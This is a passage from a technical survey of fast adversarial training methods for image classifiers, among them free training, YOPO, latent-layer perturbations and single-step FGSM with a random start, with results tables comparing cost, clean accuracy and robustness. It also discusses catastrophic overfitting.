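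| ResNet-50, ε = 2 | Clean accuracy | Robust, 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.05% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

The best m was 4, half the best value on the CIFAR datasets, and larger values lowered both accuracies.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared free training with 2-step PGD training on ResNet-50 at ε = 4. Free training with m = 4 took 3,016 minutes and reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under a 100-step attack. PGD-2 took 10,435 minutes and reached 64.1% and 36.3%. Using the larger ResNet-152 for free training nearly closed the accuracy gap, with 64.4% and 36.0%, but that network takes about 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50, or roughly 7,200 minutes. At about equal accuracy, free training therefore saved about 30% of PGD-2's training time, compared with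 about 70% on ResNet-50. The larger network also needs more computation each time it is used.

### What the replays cost

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of replay without the attack by training networks on unaltered images with different numbers of replays, m. Clean accuracy fell slightly for small m and sharply for large m, but even m = 16 reduced it less than PGD-7 training did on both CIFAR datasets.

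Replay also makes the training images less varied, because a run of 205 epochs with m = 8 goes through the data only about 26 times, and any random crop or flip stays fixed for all eight replays. Shafahi and colleagues raise the possibility of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier while it trains on something else. If most of the informative images of one class fell in the first few minibatches, the network would train without them for the rest of a long epoch.

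The more serious problem with the word "free" is that the baseline was slow. Ordinary training took 780 minutes because it used a long schedule, and 200 epochs still allow 25 passes through the data when each minibatch is replayed eight times. With the cyclic learning rate of Wong and colleagues, free training was no longer faster than PGD-7. Its 80 epochs with m = 8 amount to ten passes through the data, as many as PGD-7 needed for the same robust accuracy. A pass took equally long with either method, so the seven additional weight updates per minibatch gave no benefit.

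One possible reason is that free training needs smaller steps. The highest learning rate that worked was 0.04, compared with 0.2 for PGD. Successive updates on the same images probably push the weights in similar directions, so eight small steps may achieve little more than one large one.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues ran free training with m = 3 on a fast 15-epoch schedule designed for single-step attacks. At ε = 4, robust accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 31.1% for the original 92-epoch version. Doubling the schedule to 30 epochs raised it to 27.1%. They caution that they hadn't tuned the schedule for free training and that more epochs might close the remaining gap.

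Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, compared the methods at an equal number of passes through the data, without dividing the epochs by m. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes and kept the most robust version from each run:

| Method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 4 | 81.7 | 85.0% | 45.6% |
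| Free, m = 6 | 122.4 | 82.5% | 48.2% |
| Free, m = 8 | 163.2 | 81.2% | 48.1% |
| PGD-7 | 158.8 | 80.1% | 49.0% |
| Increasing replays | 100.5 | 84.6% | 47.8% |

Training with eight replays (m = 8) took as long as PGD-7 and gave slightly less robustness. Increasing m from 6 to 8 added a third to the training time with no gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues argue that many replays are redundant, especially early in training, and that too many cause forgetting. They cite the unstable progress of robust accuracy during runs with m = 8.

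Their own method, in the last row, starts with one replay and adds more during training. It decides when to add one by summing the absolute values of the pixel gradients over the whole training set. The gradient would be close to zero at a perturbation that truly maximises the loss, so a growing sum means that the attack is not keeping up with changes in the network, and the program adds a replay. The backward pass has already computed these gradients, so the check needs almost no extra computation. Compared with using six replays throughout, the method took 18% less time, gained two points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points of robustness.

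### The perturbation left over from the previous minibatch

The algorithm carries δ over from one minibatch to the next, which Shafahi and colleagues describe as a warm start. Wong and colleagues object that there is little reason to expect a perturbation computed for one set of images to suit the next. They suspect that the starting point helps only because it is nonzero.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with FGSM training, without replay. The runs differed only in where the step started, and the test attack used 50 steps and 10 random restarts:

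| Starting perturbation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Left over from the previous minibatch | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 85.3% | 44.0% |

Starting from a leftover perturbation worked almost as well as starting from random noise, which supports their suspicion. One step from a random start reaches 44% robust accuracy, which also suggests that most of the robustness doesn't depend on repeating minibatches.

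The experiment did not change the starting point within free training, where the starting point matters less because it affects only the first of the m passes. Later work replaced the leftover perturbation with a random one for every minibatch and still trained robust networks, so free training doesn't seem to need the warm start either.

### Why free training overfits less

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) introduced one such variant in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*. They studied the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, which is much wider in PGD training than the corresponding gap in ordinary training.

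The analysis uses algorithmic stability. Suppose two training runs use the same data except for one image. If the two finished networks always have nearly the same loss, no single image has much influence, so the network can't have memorised its training set, and the expected gap between training and test loss is provably small.

In PGD training, two networks with slightly different weights can have very different worst perturbations for the same image. In the worst case the perturbations lie on opposite sides of the bound, and this can push the runs apart at every update, even on minibatches that don't contain the changed image. In free training both runs start from the same random perturbation and take only a few steps, so the perturbations can drift apart only as far as the weights already have. With T weight updates and n training images, the bounds on the gap are of the order of

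$$\text{PGD: } \left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{free: } \frac{T^{\,\mu/(\mu+1)}}{n}$$

where λ and μ are positive constants that depend on the smoothness of the loss and on the step sizes. If T grows in proportion to n, as it does for a fixed number of epochs, the PGD bound stays constant however much data there is, while the free bound shrinks towards zero.

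Both formulas are upper limits, and a lower limit on the gap for one method doesn't prove that its actual gap is smaller, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The proofs also assume a smooth loss, a learning rate that shrinks steadily, and pixel gradients that never vanish. The experiments are more direct. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with the number of updates held equal, a ResNet-18 gave:

| Method | Passes through the data | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Gap |
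|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 200 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 200 | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 |
| Free, m = 4 | 50 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 |
| Free, m = 8 | 25 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| Free, m = 10 | 20 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 |

Free training had a much smaller gap and better test accuracy. It also did better against a random search attack that uses no gradients, which is further evidence that its robustness is real.

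The simultaneous updates may not be the main cause. Under the theory, single-step training has a bound of the same form as free training, yet its measured gap was 42.5 points. The free runs differ from the others in the table because they went through the data 20 to 50 times instead of 200, which leaves less opportunity to memorise it. The long PGD runs were also badly overfitted. When Wang and colleagues trained for 50 passes and kept the best version of each network, PGD-7 was about a point ahead of free training.

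Free training can overfit as well. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, networks with m = 2, 4 or 6 had at least 96% robust accuracy on the training images but under 15% on the test images. Only m = 8 and m = 10 narrowed the gap substantially.

Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to the TRADES loss, showing that gradient recycling works with more than one loss function. With m = 4 on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 50.4% for standard TRADES, and the gap fell from 35.3 points to 11.4.

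### Fast AdvProp and mismatched batch statistics

Recycling gradients can also fail outright, as it did when Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) tried it on AdvProp in *Fast AdvProp*. AdvProp uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on clean images and on images with natural damage such as noise or blur. It trains on every image in both clean and attacked form, with separate batch normalisation layers for each. With a 5-step attack, it takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training.

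Mei and colleagues cut the attack to one step and attacked only a fifth of the images, which reduced the computation to 1.2 times that of ordinary training. They then used the attack's backward pass, which runs on an image with random noise added, to get a weight gradient as well as the attack step. A second pass on the attacked image gives another weight gradient, and a single update combines both with the gradient from the clean images. Unlike in the original free training, the weights don't change between the two passes, so the perturbation matches the current weights. Shortening the run from 105 epochs to 87 brought the total computation down to that of ordinary training.

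The first version failed because its loss became NaN (not a number). Attacks usually run the network in test mode, where batch normalisation uses averages accumulated over earlier training, while weight updates use the averages of the current batch. When the same pass was used for both the attack and the weight update, the update mixed gradients from two differently normalised networks, which Mei and colleagues think caused the instability. The original free training avoids this mismatch because all its passes run in training mode.

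Switching the attack to current-batch averages made training stable but caused another problem. Accuracy on the attacked training images rose to 88.0%, well above the 73.3% on clean ones, although attacked images should be harder. Batch normalisation mixes information between the images in a batch, and the network had learned to use this information to help predict the labels. Shuffling the attacked images between processors before the second pass broke up the original groups and removed these clues. Accuracy on clean validation images rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

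Two adjustments to the gradients produced the rest of the gain. Attacked images go through the network twice, so Mei and colleagues halved the weight of each pass. They also rescaled the gradients of the separate normalisation layers, each of which trains on only part of the batch. Without these adjustments, the method did no better than ordinary training.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Cost | Clean accuracy | Error on damaged images |
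|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, 5 steps, cut to 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, 1 step | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 |

Fast AdvProp kept about a third of the full method's improvement on damaged images without extra computation. It has a different purpose from the other methods here, and Mei and colleagues don't report accuracy under PGD attacks. A network that trains mostly on clean images would probably do poorly against them. Raising the share of attacked images to half meant training for only 70 epochs to stay within the same compute budget, and clean accuracy fell to 75.4%, below that of ordinary training.

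## Restricting the attack to early layers or hidden features

Free training reuses each backward pass, but every attack step still runs through the whole network. YOPO (*You Only Propagate Once*; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) runs most of the steps through the first layer alone. In 476 minutes, it trained a CIFAR-10 network about as robust as one that took 2,713 minutes to train with 10-step PGD. More than half of that speedup came from a shorter training schedule rather than from the first-layer steps.

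### Splitting the gradient at the first layer

Call the first layer f₀ and the rest of the network g. By the chain rule, the gradient for the perturbation is a product of two parts:

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_0(x+\delta)^{\top}\,p, \qquad p = \nabla_{f_0} L\big(g(f_0(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

J₀ is the first layer's own derivative, which gives the effect of each pixel on each of the layer's outputs. The vector p gives the effect of each of those outputs on the loss. Computing p takes a forward and a backward pass through almost the entire network, while multiplying it by J₀ involves only one layer. YOPO therefore computes p rarely and uses it several times. YOPO-m-n handles a minibatch as follows:

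1. Start from a random perturbation δ.
2. Run one full forward and backward pass. Store p, and add the weight gradient to a running total.
3. Keep p fixed and update the perturbation n times with δ ← δ + α J₀(x+δ)ᵀp, keeping it inside the bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the minibatch has had m full passes.
5. Update the weights once, using the total.

YOPO-5-3 thus makes 15 updates to the perturbation with five full passes, which take 15F. PGD-10 makes ten updates and needs eleven passes, including the one for the weights. That takes 23F, or 33F by the K+1 rule. (Zhang and colleagues' formula takes the weight gradients after each round of cheap updates. Read literally, it needs one more pass, for a total of about 17F.)

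### What Pontryagin's maximum principle adds

Zhang and colleagues derive YOPO from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system through a series of stages. The stages are the network's layers, and the controls are each layer's weights plus the perturbation at the start. Pontryagin's maximum principle is a condition that any optimal set of controls must meet. It defines a local objective for each stage from the stage's output and the loss gradient at that output. Each control must optimize its own stage's objective when the activations and gradients have their optimal values.

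The perturbation appears only in the first stage's objective. If p were already correct, a program could find the worst perturbation using the first layer alone, without running the others. The chain rule gives only the direction of the next small step. The principle also gives a reason to take several steps on the first-layer problem before recomputing p, and it allows methods other than gradient steps.

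The theorem doesn't guarantee that a p computed at a poor perturbation is close to the correct one. It also assumes that every layer is twice differentiable. Zhang and colleagues' networks don't meet this condition because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) conclude from this in *FreeLB* that the reasons for YOPO's success remain unclear.

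### Why free training is nearly YOPO-m-1

With n = 1, each full pass of YOPO gives one perturbation step and one weight gradient, as in free training. But YOPO adds up the gradients from all m passes before updating the weights, while free training updates them after every pass. In effect, YOPO trains on a batch m times as large, with m differently perturbed copies of each image.

Zhang and colleagues delay the weight update because of momentum, a running average of past gradients that most training programs add to each update. They argue that momentum should build up across different minibatches, because overfitting becomes a serious problem if it builds up over several versions of the same images. The disadvantage is that YOPO makes only one weight update for every m full passes.

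### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, YOPO-5-10 reached 96.3% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack, compared with 96.6% for PGD-40 training. It reached this level within 250 seconds, while PGD-40 took more than 1,250. Training with shorter PGD attacks gave much lower robust accuracy, 77.0% with ten steps and 42.4% with five.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network with 34 layers. They trained with PGD for 105 epochs and with YOPO for 40, which gives the times per epoch below:

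| Method | Minutes | Minutes per epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 233 | – | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-3 | 1,134 | 10.8 | 90.1% | 39.2% |
| PGD-5 | 1,574 | 15.0 | 89.7% | 43.9% |
| PGD-10 | 2,713 | 25.8 | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Free, m = 8 | 667 | – | 86.3% | 47.0% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 299 | 7.5 | 87.3% | 43.0% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 476 | 11.9 | 86.7% | 48.0% |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times faster than PGD-10. Each epoch was 2.2 times faster, as expected from using five full passes instead of eleven, and the remaining factor of 2.6 came from running fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOPO converges in fewer epochs because every full pass contributes to the weight update. However, they chose 105 epochs for PGD because it was common practice, and Wong and colleagues showed with their cyclic schedule that PGD can also train in far fewer.

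The first-layer updates take very little time. YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both make 15 of them per minibatch, but YOPO-5-3 makes two more full passes, which account for the 4.4-minute difference between their epochs. Subtracting the time for full passes from either epoch leaves about 0.8 minutes for all 15 first-layer updates, so each takes at most 2.5% as long as a full pass.

On the smaller PreAct ResNet-18, YOPO-5-3 reached 44.7% robust accuracy, compared with 41.6% for PGD-10. YOPO-3-5 reached only 38.2%, and its clean accuracy was also lower than PGD-10's, so three full passes were too few here.

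The tests with the TRADES loss give a fairer measure of the savings, because every run lasted 105 epochs. This version uses only the final perturbation to update the weights, since adding up the intermediate gradients didn't help. With three full attack passes and four quick updates after each, training took 259 minutes instead of 633 for the standard ten-step version. Robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 46.1%, and clean accuracy from 86.1% to 87.8%. Cutting the attack to two full passes saved another 41 minutes but lowered robust accuracy to 42.5%.

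YOPO's advantage over free training is less clear. Forty epochs with five passes through the network each make 200 passes per image, close to the 205 in a typical free run, so the gap between 476 and 667 minutes may come mostly from the code. Shafahi and colleagues also pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had used a wider network and a larger batch than theirs, and that both raise robustness. When Shafahi's group used the same architecture and batch size of 256, free training with m = 10 reached 48.03%, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3, a difference of five of the 10,000 test images.

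YOPO did much worse in a later test. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) trained models with several methods, using one architecture and cyclic learning rates, and attacked them with AutoAttack. YOPO-5-3 reached 32.8% accuracy under attack after 62.5 minutes of training, free training 41.0% after 119.4 minutes, and PGD-7 48.7% after 383.2 minutes. YOPO's result also varied by several points between runs. Undertraining could explain part of its poor result. Single-step FGSM training took 100.5 minutes, and YOPO-5-3 needs more than twice as many passes per minibatch, so it must have trained for only about a quarter as many epochs as FGSM.

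### When the frozen gradient goes stale

The first layer in Zhang and colleagues' residual networks was a convolution, which is linear, so J₀ is the same for every perturbation. Because p is also fixed, all n updates that use it add the same vector. Zhu and colleagues point out that n steps of size α are then equivalent to one step of size nα. Pulling the pixels back inside the bound doesn't change this, because each pixel keeps moving in the same direction.

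With the step size of 2/255 used on CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 is therefore a five-step attack with steps of 6/255, and YOPO-3-5 is a three-step attack with steps of 10/255, which is larger than the perturbation bound. The extra updates cannot explain the four-point lead of YOPO-5-3 over PGD-5, which may come from factors such as the larger steps, the summed weight gradients or the schedule.

If the first layer is nonlinear, the updates do differ from each other, but p becomes less accurate with each one. Every update changes the first layer's outputs, which changes the activations in later layers and with them the true gradient. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, proved a limit on this error:

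$$\|p_{\text{frozen}} - p_{\text{current}}\| \le C\,\alpha\,(n-1)$$

The constant C depends on the network's depth and on how sharply its layers respond to changes. The bound on the error in training has one part that shrinks exponentially with the total number of updates, mn, and another that grows with (n−1)². Increasing the number of full passes, m, therefore always lowers the bound, but increasing the number of updates per pass, n, lowers it only up to a point.

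Experiments on MNIST fit this pattern. With m fixed at 5 or 10, robust accuracy after ten epochs fell quickly once n passed a certain value. The proof assumes smooth activations, which again excludes ReLU, and a loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation. Finding the best n for a real network therefore takes trial runs.

### First layers in transformers

Zhu and colleagues tested YOPO on RoBERTa, a Transformer language model from 2019. They perturbed the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, to improve accuracy on ordinary text. To avoid the linear case, they treated everything up to the end of the first Transformer block as the "first layer". RoBERTa-large has 24 blocks, so an update that uses only this first layer takes roughly a twenty-fourth of the computation of a full attack step. The saving would be smaller in a model with fewer blocks.

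They compared YOPO with their own method, FreeLB, which also sums the weight gradients over several full passes but makes no cheap updates. They divided YOPO's step size by n so that both methods could move the embeddings equally far. The scores are medians over five runs on three language tasks:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB, 3 passes | YOPO-3-2 | YOPO-3-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 85.6 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
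| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 67.6 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.7 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.7 |

The low-compute updates didn't help on any task, though many of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Without the smaller step size, the gap between the methods seemed to shrink, perhaps because YOPO's total movement was larger. These scores measure accuracy on normal text, so they don't show whether the low-compute updates would help against attacks.

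Dropout also makes gradients stale in these models. It switches off a random set of units in each pass, so each attack step is computed on a slightly different network. Using the same random set for all steps on a minibatch raised FreeLB's score from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE and from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA.

### Perturbing hidden features in image models

An attack could also skip the early layers by changing a hidden layer's activations instead of the pixels. If it starts halfway through the network, each step takes about F instead of 2F. Ten steps and a weight update then take about 13F instead of 23F.

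Choosing a bound for attacks on hidden activations is difficult because an attacker can change only the pixels, and a bound on activations has no fixed equivalent in pixels. An early layer of a wide residual network can have 50 times as many activations as the image has pixel values, so most small changes to the activations don't correspond to any image. Others might require a pixel change far larger than ε. A pixel change of size ε can also move the activations a lot in one image and very little in another, and these distances shift as the weights change. Latent attacks on language models also raise the question of how a bound on activations relates to changes in the input.

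*Towards Speeding up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that changes only the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. It lowers the top score and raises the second-highest, each by half the gap between them, so that the two are equal. This requires no attack gradient. Four epochs on CIFAR-10 took 2.9 minutes, compared with 7.7 for single-step training and 17.4 for PGD-7.

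They acknowledge that a small change in the logits doesn't guarantee a pixel change within ε. As a substitute, they change the logits only for images whose gap is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they attacked an ordinary network with FGSM at ε = 0.01. The average gap was 3.6 for images where the attack succeeded and 11.9 where it failed, so they chose 3.6.

Under this method, the network processes only clean images, and the main effect is to give more weight to those near the decision boundary. When the correct label's score is 3.6 above the next highest, the network assigns that label a probability of up to 97%. Tying the two scores lowers this to 50% at most, which makes the image's error signal about twenty times stronger. It is doubtful that this gives real robustness, because Qian and colleagues tested only with attacks computed on a different network. On their subset of ImageNet,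 PGD-trained networks did worse against these attacks than ordinary networks did, which suggests that the attacks were too weak to measure robustness.

Park and Lee used hidden perturbations to supplement a pixel attack instead of replacing it. A backward pass to the pixels computes the gradients at every hidden layer along the way, so these cost nothing extra. Their method, SLAT, moves the pixels and the activations of two early layers by 8/255 in the direction of each gradient's sign. One more forward and backward pass then updates the weights. To a first approximation, the hidden perturbations add a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at those layers:

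$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\|\nabla_{h_k} L\|_1$$

Here hₖ stands for the activations of layer k and ηₖ for the size of their perturbation. Smaller gradients keep the loss closer to linear, which makes a single attack step more accurate. The aim is to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

On CIFAR-10, SLAT reached 44.6% accuracy under AutoAttack after 104.6 minutes of training, while plain FGSM training took almost the same time and ended at 0.0%. SLAT was more robust than free training and slightly faster, but its robust accuracy was 4 points lower than that of PGD-7 training.

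Perturbing two deeper layers instead of the early ones brought robust accuracy back to 0.0%, even with the pixel attack still in place. Perturbing all four layers gave 43.6%. This result counts against attacks that skip the early layers to save computation. The hidden bound of 8/255 does not correspond to a pixel distance. Park and Lee kept it because it gave high robust accuracy compared with the other sizes they tried.

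*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that networks adversarially trained on pixels still have hidden layers that are vulnerable to perturbations of their activations. It proposes fine-tuning the network after the pixel-level training, which adds to the total computation.

### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid computing gradients for the input altogether. They start from the fact that a ReLU network is linear, apart from constant offsets, as long as the same units stay active. For the values z entering a ReLU layer, the layer's effect can be written as

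$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^{\top})\,z$$

where v is a vector of length one that points along the negative part of z. The formula comes from a Householder reflection, a matrix that mirrors vectors across a plane. It leaves z unchanged except for a correction in a single direction. Multiplying out all the layers gives one fixed linear map plus a correction with at most one direction per ReLU layer. The hypothesis is that small adversarial perturbations work mainly through these few directions.

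Johnson and Rim tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST, where the correction has seven directions and the images have 784 pixels. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0% of the test images. Removing the perturbations' components along the seven directions lowered the success rate to 9.2%, while removing those along seven random directions lowered it to 25.4%.

During training, the program takes the part of the signal that each ReLU layer removed and passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. This gives one vector of output scores per ReLU layer. The program adds a random multiple of each vector to the network's normal scores and penalises any change in the prediction. Like Qian and colleagues' method, this shifts only the output scores, but the shifts depend on the weights, so training can shrink them. In the trained network they were about a hundred times smaller.

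An epoch took 12.7 seconds. PGD training with K steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so the method costs as much as 2.8 PGD steps. That is 8.7 times less than 40-step training, but more than one- or two-step training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the bound as a fraction of the image's overall size:

| Bound | Ordinary | Householder | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
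| 0.010 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.020 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.075 | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 0.150 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD-3 up to a bound of 0.020, but at that bound even the ordinary network loses less than one point of accuracy, so there is little robustness to gain. At larger bounds the method clearly helps, but PGD-3 does better in nearly the same time per epoch. Johnson and Rim also selected their network from 25 random initialisations, and the time per epoch doesn't include those extra runs.

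They describe the result as evidence that training without input gradients is possible, and don't claim that it carries over to larger images. The expansion describes the network only near the clean image, because larger perturbations switch more units on or off. Deeper networks would also need more computation, since each ReLU layer adds another vector to compute. For the method to work, even this small network needed four extra ReLU layers in place of its two max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch.

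## Single-step attacks with a random start

Adversarial training with a single attack step takes two forward and two backward passes per batch, compared with eleven of each for PGD-10. For several years it seemed useless, because the resulting networks resisted only single-step attacks. Wong and colleagues made it work by starting the step from a random point inside the bound. They trained a robust ImageNet network in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours on the same machine. But the robustness can vanish suddenly partway through a run, and much of the later research is about preventing this without adding computation.

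### Early failures on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with 50 machines. They replaced half of each batch with attacked images. The attack took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely. The table compares the network with an ordinary one at ε = 16, where the iterative attacks took 20 small steps:

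| Test images | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network was almost as accurate against one-step attacks as on clean images, but training had barely improved its accuracy against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that resisting iterative attacks would require a much larger network.

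They found another problem when they trained and tested with FGSM, which steps away from the correct label. The network labelled only 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of images attacked at ε = 8, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single step makes such a simple, predictable change that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that didn't use the correct label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied.

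Networks trained at one fixed ε also became robust only at that ε. Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a random ε between 0 and 16 for each training image, but the network still failed against iterative attacks.

### A random start and a step of 1.25ε

The method of Wong and colleagues handles each batch as follows:

1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and move every pixel by α = 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
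3. Clip any total change larger than ε back to the bound.
4. Run a second forward and backward pass on the result, and update the weights.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already combined FGSM with a random start in 2017. They randomly moved every pixel up or down by ε/2 and then took a step of ε/2, so each pixel's total change was −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues compared this version with their own on MNIST, over ten runs each. The older version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, while theirs averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation below one point.

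The earlier comparison of starting points on CIFAR-10 used ε = 8/255 and a step of the same size. Larger steps could improve the result or ruin it:

| Start | Step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7, similar fast schedule | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

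Wong and colleagues conclude that the method is as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy matches the original PGD network's 45.8%, but it is 4.6 points below that of their own faster PGD run, which took more than five times as long.

To rule out that the test attacks were too weak, they also trained two small MNIST networks on which a solver can check every allowed perturbation. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe for the single-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. The check was too slow for larger bounds or larger networks.

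### The cost of an epoch and the 12-hour ImageNet run

Wong and colleagues count an epoch of their method as two ordinary epochs, because the attack and the weight update use separate passes. In their measurements, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 25.4 seconds, about twice the 13.1 seconds for free training, which uses each pass for both.

For ImageNet, they trained ResNet-50 on one machine with four consumer graphics cards and compared it with free training at m = 4:

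| Bound | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single-step | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Single-step | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Robust accuracy was about the same, but the single-step networks lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. Most of the time saved came from the shorter schedule. Fifteen epochs with two passes each make 30 passes over the data, compared with 92 for free training, and this reduction alone would cut training from 52 hours to 17. Mixed precision and smaller images account for the rest. The first six epochs used images shrunk to 160 pixels and took 20 minutes each, while the last three used full images and took 96 minutes each.

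### Catastrophic overfitting

The two runs that ended at 0.0% on CIFAR-10 were robust until they underwent what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* describes a run in which each attack started from the clean image. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

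FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the bound. If the gradient is the same everywhere in that region, one full step along its sign reaches the worst allowed perturbation. Early in training, the gradient is nearly constant there. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

Single-step training only measures the loss at the end of the step. The network can lower the loss there without lowering it at smaller perturbations, which leaves a bump in the loss surface between the clean image and the attacked one. The gradient at the clean image still points up the bump, but a full-sized step goes past it to a point where the loss is low, so training no longer corrects the bump. PGD finds the bump because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

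Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show the bump directly in *SORA*. They trained a network with FGSM at ε = 8/255 until it collapsed, then attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. The network labelled 91.3% of images correctly at 5/255 but only 38.2% at 3/255, although the smaller change should be easier to resist. Under PGD, accuracy was below 0.2% at both sizes. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, and it resembles what Kurakin and colleagues saw when they trained at a fixed ε.

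Clean accuracy usually doesn't fall during the collapse, so ordinary monitoring doesn't detect it. Wong and colleagues run a 5-step PGD attack on a single training batch after each epoch, which adds almost no computation, and stop training when robust accuracy drops. With this check, the two CIFAR-10 runs that had failed reached 38.9% and 40.4% robust accuracy, but only about 71% clean accuracy, because training stopped before the learning rate came down.

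A random start doesn't always prevent collapse. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, it raises the largest perturbation at which training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy is zero again. The limit also depends on the network. When Teymourian and colleagues tested the method of Wong and colleagues at 8/255, it reached 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on a PreAct ResNet-18 but 0.0% on a wide residual network. Collapse occurs even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters. A small vision transformer did not collapse under plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but ended at 8.0% on a medical dataset.

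### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues attribute the success of their random start to the variety of perturbations it produces. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly −ε or ε, while a random start also produces changes between those values. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tests this explanation by training with a 10-step PGD attack in which every changed pixel is forced to move by exactly −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so intermediate values are not necessary when the attack is good.

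Its own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation smaller. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

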